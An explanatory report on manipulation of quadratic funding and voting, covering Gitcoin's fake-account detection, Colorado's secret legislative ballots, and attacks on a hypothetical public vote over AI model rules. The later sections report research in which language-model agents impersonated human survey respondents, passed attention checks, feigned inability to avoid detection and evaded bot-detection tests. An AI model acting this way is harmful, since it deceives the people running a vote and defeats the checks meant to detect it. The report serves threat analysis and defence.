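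In round 11, the most useful clues were groups of accounts sharing an internet address and the dates when users had joined GitHub, a site for sharing code. A hundred donors from one address with month-old GitHub accounts are suspicious, but students at a university might share an address, and every newcomer has a new account.

BlockScience could adjust how readily the model flagged people. A setting of 50% was meant to minimize total errors, and lower settings put more weight on avoiding false accusations. Bernardineli used 20% for round 10 and 30% for the next three rounds.

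Gitcoin spent little on reviewers compared with the money at stake. In round 13, it paid 37 people $17,050 for 12,000 evaluations. In round 14, the number of donors more than doubled, but Gitcoin cut the evaluations to 3,000 at $1 each, saving between $10,000 and $15,000. It later concluded that the model had relied too heavily on the rules because it had fewer human verdicts to learn from.

### How far to trust the flags

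Gitcoin checked the system by dividing the number of flagged accounts by the number of fake accounts it estimated from the human reviews. The result was 83% in round 11, 84% in round 13 and 162% in round 14. For round 12, it was 170% using the lower estimate of fake accounts and about 106% using the higher one.

Bernardineli described the 83% in round 11 as the share of fake accounts caught, which is true only if every flag was correct. Suppose there are 100 fake accounts and the system flags 83 accounts, of which 40 belong to honest people. The ratio is still 83%, but the system has caught only 43 fakes. The ratio can therefore be near 100% even if the system flags many honest people and misses many fake accounts. None of these reports includes the number of flagged accounts that were really fake.

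Still, the round 14 figures set a minimum for wrongful exclusions. The system flagged 16,073 accounts, while the best estimate of the number of fake accounts was 9,916, with a range of 8,585 to 11,247. Even if the true number was at the top of that range and the system caught every fake account, more than 4,800 of the flagged accounts belonged to honest donors. Using the best estimate, the minimum is more than 6,100, or 38% of those excluded.

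This calculation assumes the reviewers' verdicts were correct. The reviewers could not be certain who was behind an account, and they could only recognise tricks they knew about. If skilled attackers got past both the reviewers and the model, the real number of fake accounts was higher than every estimate in the table.

*Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58% of the accounts excluded in round 15 held a Gitcoin Passport, a collection of identity credentials. Either many fake accounts had obtained credentials or many real accounts were wrongly excluded, and we can't tell which from this figure alone.

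Disruption Joe, who led the fraud team, used an invented example to defend detecting fake accounts after they had been let in. In it, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. A strict identity check might admit 20 people fully and 20 partially, and shut out the rest. A detection system might let everyone in and then remove 15 accounts, two of them by mistake, leaving 78 real people and 7 fakes. He asked which result was closer to the goal of giving the many more say than the wealthy.

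Another participant replied that Gitcoin was only guessing that 85 good accounts would be left, and that the number might be 35. Attackers also keep inventing new tricks, at far less cost than defenders spend on finding them. The figures from round 14 support the doubt about Gitcoin's guess. In the invented example, 13 of the 15 removals (about 87%) are correct, while Gitcoin's own estimates imply that at most about 62% of the removals in round 14 were correct.

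### Looking for suspicious success

Jiajia and colleagues proposed a test for collusion that does not depend on recognising individual tricks. Colluders want as much matching as possible from a given sum, so the test identifies groups of donors who come close to the maximum. It calculates the most matching each group could have attracted by dividing its money differently, then subtracts what the group actually attracted. A small difference, called the "optimality gap", is suspicious.

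If four donors with $25 each back four different projects, the projects receive $100 in total, with no match. If each donor instead divides the money evenly among all four projects, each project gets (4 × √6.25)² = $100, or $400 in total. No arrangement gives more than $400, so the gap from the maximum is $300 in the first case and zero in the second.

The gap is also zero if four strangers each give $25 to the same project because they like it, since (4 × √25)² is $400 as well. The test finds donations that work efficiently, and honest donors can give as efficiently as colluding ones. Jiajia and colleagues meant it to select cases for human review. They inserted simulated attacks into Gitcoin's data, including one by three donors on nine projects, and reported that the test could detect most efficient schemes. They did not publish error rates for real donors.

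Other researchers have looked for patterns in the network of who supports what. DuPont used a neural network to merge DAO voters who behaved alike, and noted that the results are sensitive to which features of the voters' behaviour the model uses and to its settings.

Miller and colleagues had little data for identifying which Gitcoin donors belonged to the same communities. They first tried public records of event attendance and club membership, but only about 20% of donors had any. They then tried grouping donors who had given to exactly the same set of projects. A bot network whose accounts all donated to the same projects would fall into a single group, but its owner could avoid this by adding a different $1 donation to each account.

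For round 15, Gitcoin replaced the BlockScience model with a set of separate scores, each based on a different sign of fakery. One commenter on the change advised assuming that every detection method has a "half-life", because attackers adapt to it. Another suggested testing each method on people known to be genuine and rejecting any that flagged them. Gitcoin replied that it already kept a list of such people. A public vote on model behaviour rules would also need such a list, ideally including people new to the internet service that runs the vote.

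### Gitcoin since 2022

From GG20, its twentieth programme round, Gitcoin relied on both the discount for connected donors and a second tool, and it proposed the same combination for GG23. By then its rounds were shrinking fast, according to figures in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*.

| Round | Date | Matching pool | Donations | Donors | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG22 | October–November 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 | 496 |
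| GG23 | April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 | 235 |
| GG24 | October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 | 64 |

The last row covers only the two quadratic funding rounds that Giveth ran for Gitcoin. These accepted a narrower range of projects, which partly explains the fall. Smaller rounds are also more tempting to attack because each donated dollar directs more matching money. The average was about $5 in GG22 and about $8 in GG24.

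Gitcoin closed its software business, Grants Lab, in 2025. The Defiant's *Gitcoin to Shut Down Grants Lab* (2025) reports that the company saw no clear path to profit. Gitcoin then stopped relying on quadratic funding alone in GG24. It distributed about $1.8 million through six methods, including prediction markets, rewards for completed work and "conviction voting", in which support counts for more the longer a voter maintains it. The privacy category used encrypted votes to make collusion harder.

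The organisers' main complaint about quadratic funding was that it missed important work. In the round for technical standards and data tools, donations were concentrated on products that donors could see and use, and less reached the infrastructure beneath them. This problem can arise even when every donor is real and honest, because donors reward what they notice.

In early 2026, Mathilda DV.eth's *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* proposed replacing the large rounds with small campaigns for hand-picked projects, which would receive money as they reached agreed milestones. The proposal warned that a general grants programme was drifting "toward irrelevance". MathildaDV's first-quarter budget report, *Gitcoin DAO* (2026), confirmed that Gitcoin Grants would close in the second quarter.

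By July the plan had changed again. Gitcoin (2026) was building an app that points people to local shops, events and volunteer work, and its token holders had approved a budget of about $1.2 million for the second half of the year. It still had a $10.2 million matching pool reserved for public goods. It planned to spend some of that pool on an October round at its first pilot location, and to keep using quadratic funding as one of several tools, mainly for people outside cryptocurrency.

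Owocki wrote that the market for funding public goods "completely evaporated" as investors moved their money to AI, and also blamed the retreat on years of internal conflict and overspending. *Transition Stewards Meetings* adds weak demand and the lack of steady revenue. Gitcoin's leaders did not list fake accounts among their reasons. The stewards set December 2026 as the date to expand or abandon the new plan, and had not decided whether Gitcoin would continue under its own name, pass to another organisation or wind down.

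## What happened in the Colorado legislature

The organisers of a quadratic vote in the Colorado legislature knew every voter by name, while Gitcoin had to guess which of its donors were real people. Knowing the voters kept out fake accounts, but legislators still had reason to trade votes, and lobbyists had reason to ask legislators for their votes.

Colorado lawmakers propose more spending each year than the state can afford. In 2019, they had $40 million for new bills, according to The Colorado Sun. Democrats in the House had previously set priorities by asking each member to pick 10 or 15 bills and adopting those that most members chose. Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, thought this method showed too little about which bills really mattered to members. A mutual friend then introduced him to Glen Weyl.

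Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* describes the first vote. The 41 House Democrats each had 100 tokens to divide among 107 bills. Nobody put all 100 on one bill, and many members spread their tokens thinly, since a member's first vote on each bill took only one token. A bill guaranteeing women equal pay for equal work came first by a wide margin, and Hansen reported a "clear separation" between the favourites and the rest.

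A member who cast one vote on each of 100 bills would have cast ten times as many votes as a colleague who put everything on a single bill, but revealed very little about her priorities. Without the individual ballots, nobody can recount the vote under another rule to measure the effect of the quadratic rule.

### How the votes worked

RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, helped run the 2019 vote and later built its own software for the legislature. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes how the practice spread. Senate Democrats held their own poll in 2021, and Senate Republicans joined in 2022. In 2023, only the two Democratic groups took part.

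The table also includes budget figures for 2022 and 2023 from two reports by the public radio station KUNC, *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* and *Colorado Democrats defend use of secret ballots at the Capitol*.

| Year | Who voted | Bills on the ballot | Money available for new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House Democrats | 107 | $40 million |
| 2021 | House and Senate Democrats | More than 80 | $50 million |
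| 2022 | House and Senate Democrats, Senate Republicans | – | $40 million |
| 2023 | House and Senate Democrats | 140 | About $130 million |

Each member received a personal link to the ballot by email. In 2022, members had four days to vote. By 2023, each had 99 credits instead of 100, as KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reported. Nine votes on a bill take 81 credits and ten take 100, so no member could spend the whole budget on one bill.

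When voting closed, RadicalxChange added up the votes for each bill, emailed the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual score sheets, according to the Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024). Party leaders saw how popular each bill was, but not who had voted for it.

Each voter on the closed list had the same number of credits and a personal link, but the link did not show who was using it. A member could have forwarded hers to someone else or voted while a lobbyist watched, though there are no reports that anyone did. After RadicalxChange deleted the score sheets, members could not check whether it had recorded their votes correctly, and nobody could recount a disputed total.

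### Lobbyists and a wildfire bill

The main evidence of outside pressure comes from Kerry Donovan, then a Democratic state senator. She told KUNC in 2022 that lobbyists knew exactly when the survey took place. She said members were increasingly getting personal emails on the eve of the vote from lobbyists who wanted them to "prioritize" a bill. Asked whether lobbyists could manipulate the survey, she said, "It certainly can."

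Donovan also blamed the survey for the failure of one of her own bills. The bill would have spent $3 million a year on a larger team to investigate wildfires. She introduced it while investigators were still looking for the cause of the most destructive fire in Colorado's history. The state's top firefighting officials supported it and the Senate passed it unanimously, but the House never gave it another hearing, and it lapsed when the session ended on 11 May 2022. Donovan said she saw no logical explanation except that the bill had not ranked high enough in the survey.

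She may well be right about the ranking, but a low rank does not show that anyone manipulated the vote. The bill would have taken 7.5% of the $40 million available that year. Senators could vote for it on the floor without giving up anything else, but in the survey, any credits they spent on it were unavailable for other bills. A proposal that everybody supports mildly can therefore pass a floor vote unanimously and do badly in the survey. Donovan did not identify a lobbyist who had worked against her bill or a result that the emails had changed.

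Emailing lawmakers before a vote is ordinary lobbying, and it becomes vote buying only if the lobbyist offers something in return. But because each additional vote on an item uses more credits than the last, lobbyists, like vote buyers, gain by asking many members for a few votes each.

Hansen defended the secret ballot, telling KUNC that anonymity prevented "undue pressure by peers" and revealed what members really wanted to fund. House Speaker Julie McCluskie made the same argument. Senate President Steve Fenberg said the survey was more open than the previous process, in which leaders just announced which bills would get money.

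Hansen and Donovan were partly talking about different things. A secret ballot makes it hard for a party leader or lobbyist to punish a member for her vote, because the totals do not show how she voted, but it does not stop them from trying to persuade her beforehand. Donovan's account shows that lobbyists tried, but the emails might have had little effect, since a member could ignore them without anyone finding out.

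### How much the rankings mattered

Hansen said that the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. In KUNC's *Secret survey results reveal top bills at state Capitol* (2023), he said this is because higher-ranked bills generally come up for a vote earlier in the session and so have a better chance of passing. Fenberg denied that the survey was a "determining factor" and called it one data point in a complex decision.

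The correlation alone does not show that the rankings affected which bills passed, because bills that lawmakers like would pass more often even if leaders never saw the survey. Among the exceptions was a bill creating an "In God We Trust" licence plate, which ranked at the bottom of the Democrats' priorities in 2023 but still became law, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Bargaining between the parties could get a poorly ranked bill passed. Still, Hansen's account of the schedule makes it likely that the rankings had some influence, and anyone who could move a bill up the list would probably have improved its chances.

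State agencies in Colorado began using quadratic ballots in 2020 to choose their goals for the year. RadicalxChange reports that the governor's office did not adopt some of the results, which disappointed some participants. Nobody has reported manipulation in those votes, but participants had less to gain from manipulating them because the governor could ignore the outcome.

### The fight over publication

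In 2022, KUNC asked for three years of survey results. Legislative leaders refused, arguing that the results were "work product", internal documents that officials may withhold. That autumn, the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition told the leaders that the survey broke the state's open meetings law.

The leaders kept the secret ballot in 2023 but released the totals in April. Wildfire detection cameras, mental health programmes and energy efficiency ranked near the top, while a proposed office for eating disorders and a bill to improve access for disabled people ranked near the bottom. In earlier years, the camera proposal had repeatedly ranked low and failed in the House without a public vote. The totals did not show who had changed their minds about the cameras, or why.

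Totals also don't show whether support for a bill is broad or intense. A bill with 20 votes might have one vote each from 20 members, who spent 20 credits between them, or five votes each from four members, who spent 100. Someone looking for a pact would be more interested in the second pattern, but couldn't distinguish it from the first using the published totals.

Barbara Kirkmeyer, a Republican senator, proposed an amendment to make the results public records. The Senate rejected the amendment without any other member speaking on it, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers block effort to require public access to secret survey results* (2023) reported. In July 2023, a conservative nonprofit called the Public Trust Institute and a Colorado resident, David Fornof, sued the legislature and several of its members.

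### Why the court found a secret ballot

Judge David Goldberg ruled on the case on 5 January 2024. Under Colorado's open meetings law, which voters approved in 1972, the making of public policy "may not be conducted in secret". The law applies whenever two or more members of a state body gather to discuss public business, including electronically. Goldberg therefore had to decide whether the survey was a meeting.

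The legislature's lawyers argued that the vote was not a meeting, because members filled in their ballots alone and discussed nothing. Goldberg disagreed. He reasoned that members exchanged views about which bills should go first when they ranked them and RadicalxChange passed the result back. He called this a "serial meeting", a series of separate contacts that together amount to a single meeting. No Colorado appeals court had ruled on such meetings, so he relied on decisions from other states, including Nevada and Hawaii.

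He then considered the ban on secret ballots, which the legislature had added to the law in 2012 after an appeals court allowed a city council to fill vacancies by secret ballot. Under the ban, a public body may not adopt a policy or "position" through a vote that hides from the public who voted or how they voted. The lawyers argued that the survey adopted nothing, since every bill still needed public hearings and votes. Goldberg held that the Democrats had adopted a position on how to proceed during the session. In his view, the law protects the public's access to the whole decision-making process, not only the final vote.

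At a hearing the month before, Goldberg had asked whether the system gave lawmakers a "cloak" to hide how strongly they felt about public matters, according to KUNC's *Judge orders Colorado lawmakers to stop using secret ballot system*. Quadratic voting is meant to measure that strength of feeling, and he thought constituents were entitled to see it.

Goldberg did not object to quadratic voting, which he called "a useful tool" for lawmakers with many bills, little time and preferences of different strengths. His order prohibited them from using it "without full transparency". He did not specify how they should comply, reasoning that courts should not dictate a legislature's procedures. But he wrote that disclosing individual results would do the defendants little or no harm. The Colorado Sun reported that Democrats could continue to use quadratic voting if they made lawmakers' votes public.

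The ruling is a poor argument for publishing individual ballots in a public vote on model behaviour rules. Goldberg based it on constituents' right to hold their representatives to account, and a member of the public who votes represents only herself. His reasoning would fit better if a developer gave the decision to a council whose members represented particular regions or organisations.

### Vote trading and the deleted ballots

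Goldberg wrote that a lawmaker's rankings reveal "strategic considerations, trading relationships, and sympathetic ideologies", which may conflict with what she tells her constituents. But he did not find that anyone had traded votes in the survey. The two sides had agreed on the facts and disagreed only about the law.

The plaintiffs also wanted the individual score sheets. The defendants said they had asked RadicalxChange for them during the lawsuit and learned that it had "immediately deleted" them. Goldberg dismissed this part of the case, partly because Colorado law requires a separate lawsuit to obtain public records. He added that the plaintiffs had not shown that the score sheets existed.

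Conditions in the legislature were good for vote trading. Members knew one another, sponsored different bills and had many chances to return a favour, and the ballot listed dozens of bills on which they could trade support. Ballot secrecy made deals harder to enforce, but lawmakers who work together all year may keep their promises anyway.

The little that Hansen and RadicalxChange revealed about the ballots does not help determine whether members colluded. In 2019, ten members could have agreed to cast three votes on each of ten favourite bills. Their votes would have been widely spread, like those on many of the real ballots, but an honest member with ten priorities could have voted the same way.

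Even the score sheets might not have shown whether members traded votes. Members of the same party often agree, so overlapping votes would be weak evidence of a deal. Stronger evidence would be two members casting many votes for each other's bills on subjects in which neither had previously shown an interest. Without the ballots, nobody can confirm or rule out vote trading, so the lack of a proven case is not evidence that the ballot resisted collusion.

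### What lawmakers did next

Defending the survey had cost the legislature at least $54,000 in legal bills, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers’ legal defense of secret ballot system cost at least $54k*. In March 2024, two months after the ruling, the legislature changed the open meetings law for its own members. *Senate Bill 24-157* (2024) exempts written communication between lawmakers, including email and text messages, although the public can still request records of it under a separate law. For some of the law's requirements on meetings, such as public notice, the bill counts a quorum only if its members take part at the same time, which weakens the argument that a series of smaller conversations can add up to a meeting.

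Fenberg said he had been working on the bill for more than a year and wanted to clarify the rules, Jeffrey Roberts reported in *Polis signs bill exempting state legislators*. Roberts directs the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition, which objected that lawmakers could now debate public business by text message without the public ever knowing.

The bill did not change the wording of the ban on secret ballots. Lawmakers might still argue that an online ballot is written communication between them and therefore exempt from the whole open meetings law. An opponent could answer that a vote is more than an exchange of messages. The question did not arise that spring because the Democrats had decided to make their next survey public.

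In April 2024, Democrats in the Colorado legislature asked their members to choose a limited number of bills in three categories: tax credits, bills that needed less than $200,000 and bills that needed more. More than 200 proposals were competing for about $25 million. Members filled in a Google form, and four days later the party published each member's choices. Participation was optional, and some members did not take part.

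Goodland reports in *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want* that this process replaced the quadratic system. The Democrats thus gave up quadratic voting as well as secrecy, although the court had objected only to the secrecy. Five bills tied for first place in the most expensive category among Senate Democrats, and two tied among House Democrats. Some of those ties would probably have been broken if members could have put several votes on a favourite, as the "clear separation" of 2019 suggests.

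Publishing the choices gave voters information they had never had. They could see, for example, that Fenberg had given high priority to a bill on noise and lead pollution from small aircraft. But lobbyists and colleagues could also see the choices and check whether a member had kept a promise. A public list makes it easier for outsiders to look for vote trades, but also helps the people making those trades enforce them.

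Campaigners have since tried to reverse the changes to the open meetings law. Jon Caldara, a libertarian activist, withdrew a ballot initiative to repeal them (KUNC, *Group abandons ballot initiative to restore Colorado legislature transparency rules*, 2024). A bill introduced the following year also proposed repeal (Colorado General Assembly, *Government Transparency Laws*, 2025), but Caldara was still criticising the exemptions in February 2026 (Colorado Politics, 2026).

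A broader initiative would have added a right to know the affairs of government to the state constitution. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that the board that reviews proposed ballot measures narrowly rejected the initiative in April 2026, and that its supporters planned to appeal. *Wrap-up* (Roberts, 2026) reported that lawmakers also rejected two bills that year to make groups within the legislature disclose their finances. There appear to be no public reports of a quadratic vote in the legislature since 2023, or of another open survey since 2024.

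## Which attacks would work on a vote over model behaviour

Nobody appears to have reported an attack on a quadratic vote about AI behaviour. The few such votes so far were small research exercises like Inclusive.AI, where the organisers picked the participants and the result bound no developer. We can therefore only infer which attacks would work on a real vote from the arithmetic of quadratic voting and from how people have manipulated other votes, online surveys and public consultations.

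### What would change

A vote on model behaviour rules would offer no matching funds or free tokens, so the people who cheated on Gitcoin for money would stay away unless the organiser paid participants, as researchers often do. The remaining attackers would care about the result. A food supplement company would gain if voters rejected a rule telling the model to say plainly when a claim is pseudoscience. A government might want the model to treat its territorial claims as settled. Some users want fewer refusals. The developer also has a stake, because a more cautious model may lose customers.

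A default that 1,000 voters choose could apply to everyone who uses the model, so the value of winning depends on the number of users, while the cost of an attack depends on the number of voters. On Gitcoin, by contrast, no project could win more than the pool held.

The electorate would also be open, possibly worldwide, so a foreign attacker could take part and would be hard to punish. The ballot would contain many rules, and the developer would have to write out the winning ones and then train the model to follow them. An attacker could therefore interfere before, during or after the vote.

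### Thirteen accounts against a thousand voters

Suppose 1,000 honest voters have 100 credits each and spread them evenly over ten rules. Each voter spends 10 credits on every rule and casts √10, or about 3.16, votes on it. On one rule, 520 voters are in favour and 480 against, so it leads by 40 people, or about 126 votes. A fake account that spends all its credits against this rule casts 10 votes, so 13 fake accounts are enough to defeat it. If each person had one vote on every rule, the attacker would need 41 fake accounts.

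Bribery takes even fewer people. If a bribed supporter of the rule spends everything against it, the rule loses her 3.16 votes and its opponents gain 10, which changes the lead by 13.16. Bribing ten such supporters is enough. With one vote per person, each switch changes the lead by only 2, so it would take 21.

With m rules and B credits, an honest voter who spreads her credits evenly casts √(B/m) votes on each rule, while a fake account that puts all its credits on one rule casts √B votes on it. The fake account therefore has as many votes on that rule as √m honest voters, whatever the budget. If a rule leads by d honest voters, an attacker needs more than d/√m fake accounts to overturn it. On a ballot with 25 rules, 9 fake accounts would overturn a 40-person lead.

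The attacker gains this advantage by voting on fewer rules than the honest voters do. To overturn t rules that all have the same lead, she needs more than d × √(t/m) accounts. To overturn all ten rules in the example, she would need 41, as many as in a head count.

Honest voters can concentrate their credits too, but this protects a rule only if they concentrate their credits on that rule. Throughout the table, 52% of those who vote on the rule support it.

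| How the 1,000 honest voters spend their credits | For and against | Lead in votes | Fake accounts needed | Needed with one vote per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all ten rules | 520–480 | 126 | 13 | 41 |
| Evenly on four rules each, so that every rule gets 400 voters | 208–192 | 80 | 9 | 17 |
| Everything on one rule each, so that every rule gets 100 voters | 52–48 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything on the rule under attack | 520–480 | 400 | 41 | 41 |

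When people concentrate on different rules, each rule has fewer votes to defend it. A real ballot would probably include some rules that draw many votes and others that draw few. A rule on a famous controversy, such as whether the model should give political opinions, would attract many credits and be harder to overturn. An obscure rule about health claims might attract very few, making it easier for the supplement company to change.

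The example also assumes a close result and a small electorate. If the rule led by 600 to 400, the attacker would need 64 accounts, and if 100,000 people voted and split 52% to 48%, she would need 1,265.

### Fake accounts

This attack would work just as well on a vote over model behaviour, and the evidence for it is the strongest. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that state investigators found nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments to be fake. A 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of the rules. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million against them. The firms behind these comments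 had copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

The campaign paid about 49 cents per comment. A fake ballot would cost more if each voter needed an account, but it would also achieve more, because every accepted account changes the total in a vote. The commission did not have to agree with the side that sent more comments, and documents from the campaign described the aim as giving its chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

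Fake voters, unlike form letters, might have to answer unfamiliar questions, which language models can now do. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to fill in surveys. Each fake respondent had an age, income, education level and home state, gave answers consistent with them, and made plausible typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It also avoided giving itself away by declining 97.7% of tasks that hardly any human could do, such as reciting the US constitution.

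One added sentence was enough to coordinate all the fake respondents. When they were told never to answer negatively about China, the share naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. When told to favour one party, they changed their answers about candidates but still reported the party loyalties Westwood had assigned them. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, so the proportions are similar to those in the ten-rule example.

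Such an attack doesn't need much equipment. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small, freely available models on one computer and had them attempt a test survey 600 times. The models passed the attention checks in the text and image sections every time, and all the attempts took about three hours. At that speed, one computer could fill in 13 ballots in about four minutes. However, the survey was on the researchers' own test site, where no company was trying to keep the models out.

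Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) criticise Westwood's study on similar grounds in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that completing one survey is much easier than lasting in a managed panel, where the company follows members over time, checks their devices and looks for odd patterns across surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Such monitoring would give an open vote little protection, though, because most voters would be new and have no history to check.

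Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best measurements so far. They gave a survey containing 12 AI detection tests to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. Only 2.4% of the in-person respondents failed any of the five tests that worked best. On the platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

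The five tests caught every run by six agents whose designers had never seen the survey, but never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. That designer did not try to beat one of the tests, reCAPTCHA. The seventh agent cost $6.23 per survey, while human participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could make money with it. But an attacker who wants to change a rule doesn't need to make money from the ballot, and thirteen runs would cost her $81 plus the price of the accounts.

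A quadratic ballot would also give these tests little data. The most effective one analysed how people type, and a voter who enters ten numbers or moves ten sliders hardly types. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, developed a detector that compares each respondent's written answers, for example by how much they vary in length. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of real people, it caught 28% of the respondents that an AI agent had imitated from start to finish, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors. Its accuracy fell as Wang and colleagues removed written questions. An organiser could add written questions to the ballot, but would lose honest voters who didn't want to write.

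Open recruitment makes the problem worse. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) describes suspicious answers that looked like ordinary participation and could pass the usual checks.

Some older clues to manipulation can also mislead. In 2026, New Mexico's environment department received 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) describes the state attorney general's review. Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from 9,000 internet addresses, most of which had sent only one. About 4,700 other comments, mostly against the project, came from 17 addresses.

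If the department had deleted comments from shared addresses, it would have removed thousands of objections and kept most of the supporting letters, even though residents and elected officials had complained that supporting comments carried their names without permission. The 17 addresses could also belong to organisations that submitted comments for real members. The attorney general stressed that his review did not establish who was responsible for any comment. By then the department had changed its comment portal, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

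### Vote trading

Vote trading would only partly work. A long ballot offers many possible deals, but most voters in an open vote would be strangers who could not check whether others kept their side of a deal.

Suppose a second rule in the example also leads by 520 to 480. One group of voters strongly opposes the first rule and mildly supports the second, and another group does the reverse. Without a deal, 13 people from each group could defeat both rules if they spent all their credits against the rule they opposed and stopped supporting the other one. If they instead agreed to spend 50 credits each against both rules, nine people from each group would be enough, reducing the total from 26 to 18. With one vote per person on each rule, the same deal would need 42 people.

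A saving of eight people is modest, and each of the 18 would have to vote against a rule she mildly supports and trust the others to do the same. Organisations that issued recommended ballots could arrange larger deals, but this is inferred from the theory rather than from any documented trade.

### Vote buying

Vote buying carries over fully if the buyer can check how the sellers vote, and less well if she cannot. She does not need to know how they would otherwise have voted. A seller who already opposed the rule adds 6.84 votes against it by spending all her credits on it, and one who supported it changes the total by 13.16. Any 19 of the 1,000 voters would therefore be enough if they kept their promises. At $100 each, they would cost $1,900, a small sum for a company with a product at stake.

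A secret ballot would stop vote buyers from checking votes the way Gitcoin's project owners could on the blockchain, so some sellers could take the money and vote as they liked.

A buyer can get around ballot secrecy by buying accounts instead of votes and filling in the ballots herself. This is a Sybil attack with accounts that real people opened. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in survey fraud, including Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker accounts.

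The net neutrality campaign suggests how attackers choose between real and invented people. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the industry group hired six firms to attract commenters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, as Arbel reported, firms in the campaign made up millions of comments, presumably because this was cheaper than persuading people. Stricter identity checks would make inventing people more expensive, so some attackers would go back to paying real ones.

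### Lobbying and mass campaigns

The personal emails that Colorado's lobbyists sent to legislators would have no close equivalent in a vote among thousands of strangers. Mass campaigns would work just as well, though, and they need no fake accounts or bribes. If a campaign group persuaded 19 of the 480 opponents to spend all their credits against the rule, the rule would fail. With one vote per person on each rule, persuading those 19 could not have changed the result, because they had already voted against it.

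The organiser could not tell from the ballots whether the 19 cared that much or were following the group's advice. Supporters could run their own campaign, but then the result would depend partly on which side was better organised.

Software has made such campaigns easy to run. Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances, according to a Los Angeles Times story republished by Government Technology. The comments came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The agency's board then rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5, and Canary Media reported that environmental groups wanted officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake. The vote was close enough for the comments to have mattered, but the fact that it came after them doesn't show that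 they changed any member's mind.

Voters may also ask an AI model how to spend their credits, perhaps even the model whose rules are on the ballot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but the figure suggests that many real people look for outside help. If several hundred voters asked the same model, they might cast similar ballots without coordinating, and the model's developer would have influenced them all.

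### Wording and choice of options

Anyone who controls the questions can influence any vote, as the redrafted Inclusive.AI ballot suggested, so this attack would work just as well on a vote over model behaviour. Quadratic voting also makes some kinds of manipulation more effective than they would be under one person, one vote.

One trick is to list the same rule several times. Suppose 100 people care about whether the model should write erotic fiction, and each spends all 100 of their credits on the subject. Forty are in favour and 60 against, so a single rule fails by 400 votes to 600, at 10 votes each. Now suppose the ballot has three slightly different versions of the rule. The opponents have to defeat all three, so each of them splits their credits evenly and casts about 5.8 votes against every version, for a total of 346 votes per version. If the supporters all put their credits on one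 version, it gets 400 votes and passes. In a head count where people could vote on every version, each version would lose by 60 to 40.

The supporters would need to know which version to choose, but a campaign group could tell them. If the public could propose rules, the group could also submit the extra versions. An organiser could prevent this by merging near-identical proposals, but deciding which ones to merge would give the organiser some power over the result.

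An attacker could also make the ballot longer. Adding 15 harmless rules to the ten in the example would tempt honest voters to spread their credits more thinly, so the attacker would need 9 fake accounts instead of 13. No recorded quadratic vote seems to have suffered from either trick, so the argument for taking them seriously depends on the arithmetic.

### Misreading or ignoring the result

The developer could disregard a quadratic vote on model behaviour as easily as any other public vote. OpenAI kept this discretion in its 2025 exercise, deciding internally which of the resulting proposals to adopt. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the developer out of the group of voters in its model of public control, because the developer ultimately decides how the system works. The paper warns that developers can easily cite technical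 requirements to disregard public opinion altogether in choices about an AI system's design. To limit this, it suggests letting a deliberative council, advised by experts, decide how much weight each group's preferences should have.

A developer can weaken a rule without openly rejecting it. If voters approve a rule that a model should refuse only requests that would cause "direct, concrete harm", the developer still has to decide whether that includes bad financial advice. It could also add exceptions or let business customers switch the rule off. Voters on the losing side who have friends inside the company might achieve more at this stage than they could have with fake accounts.

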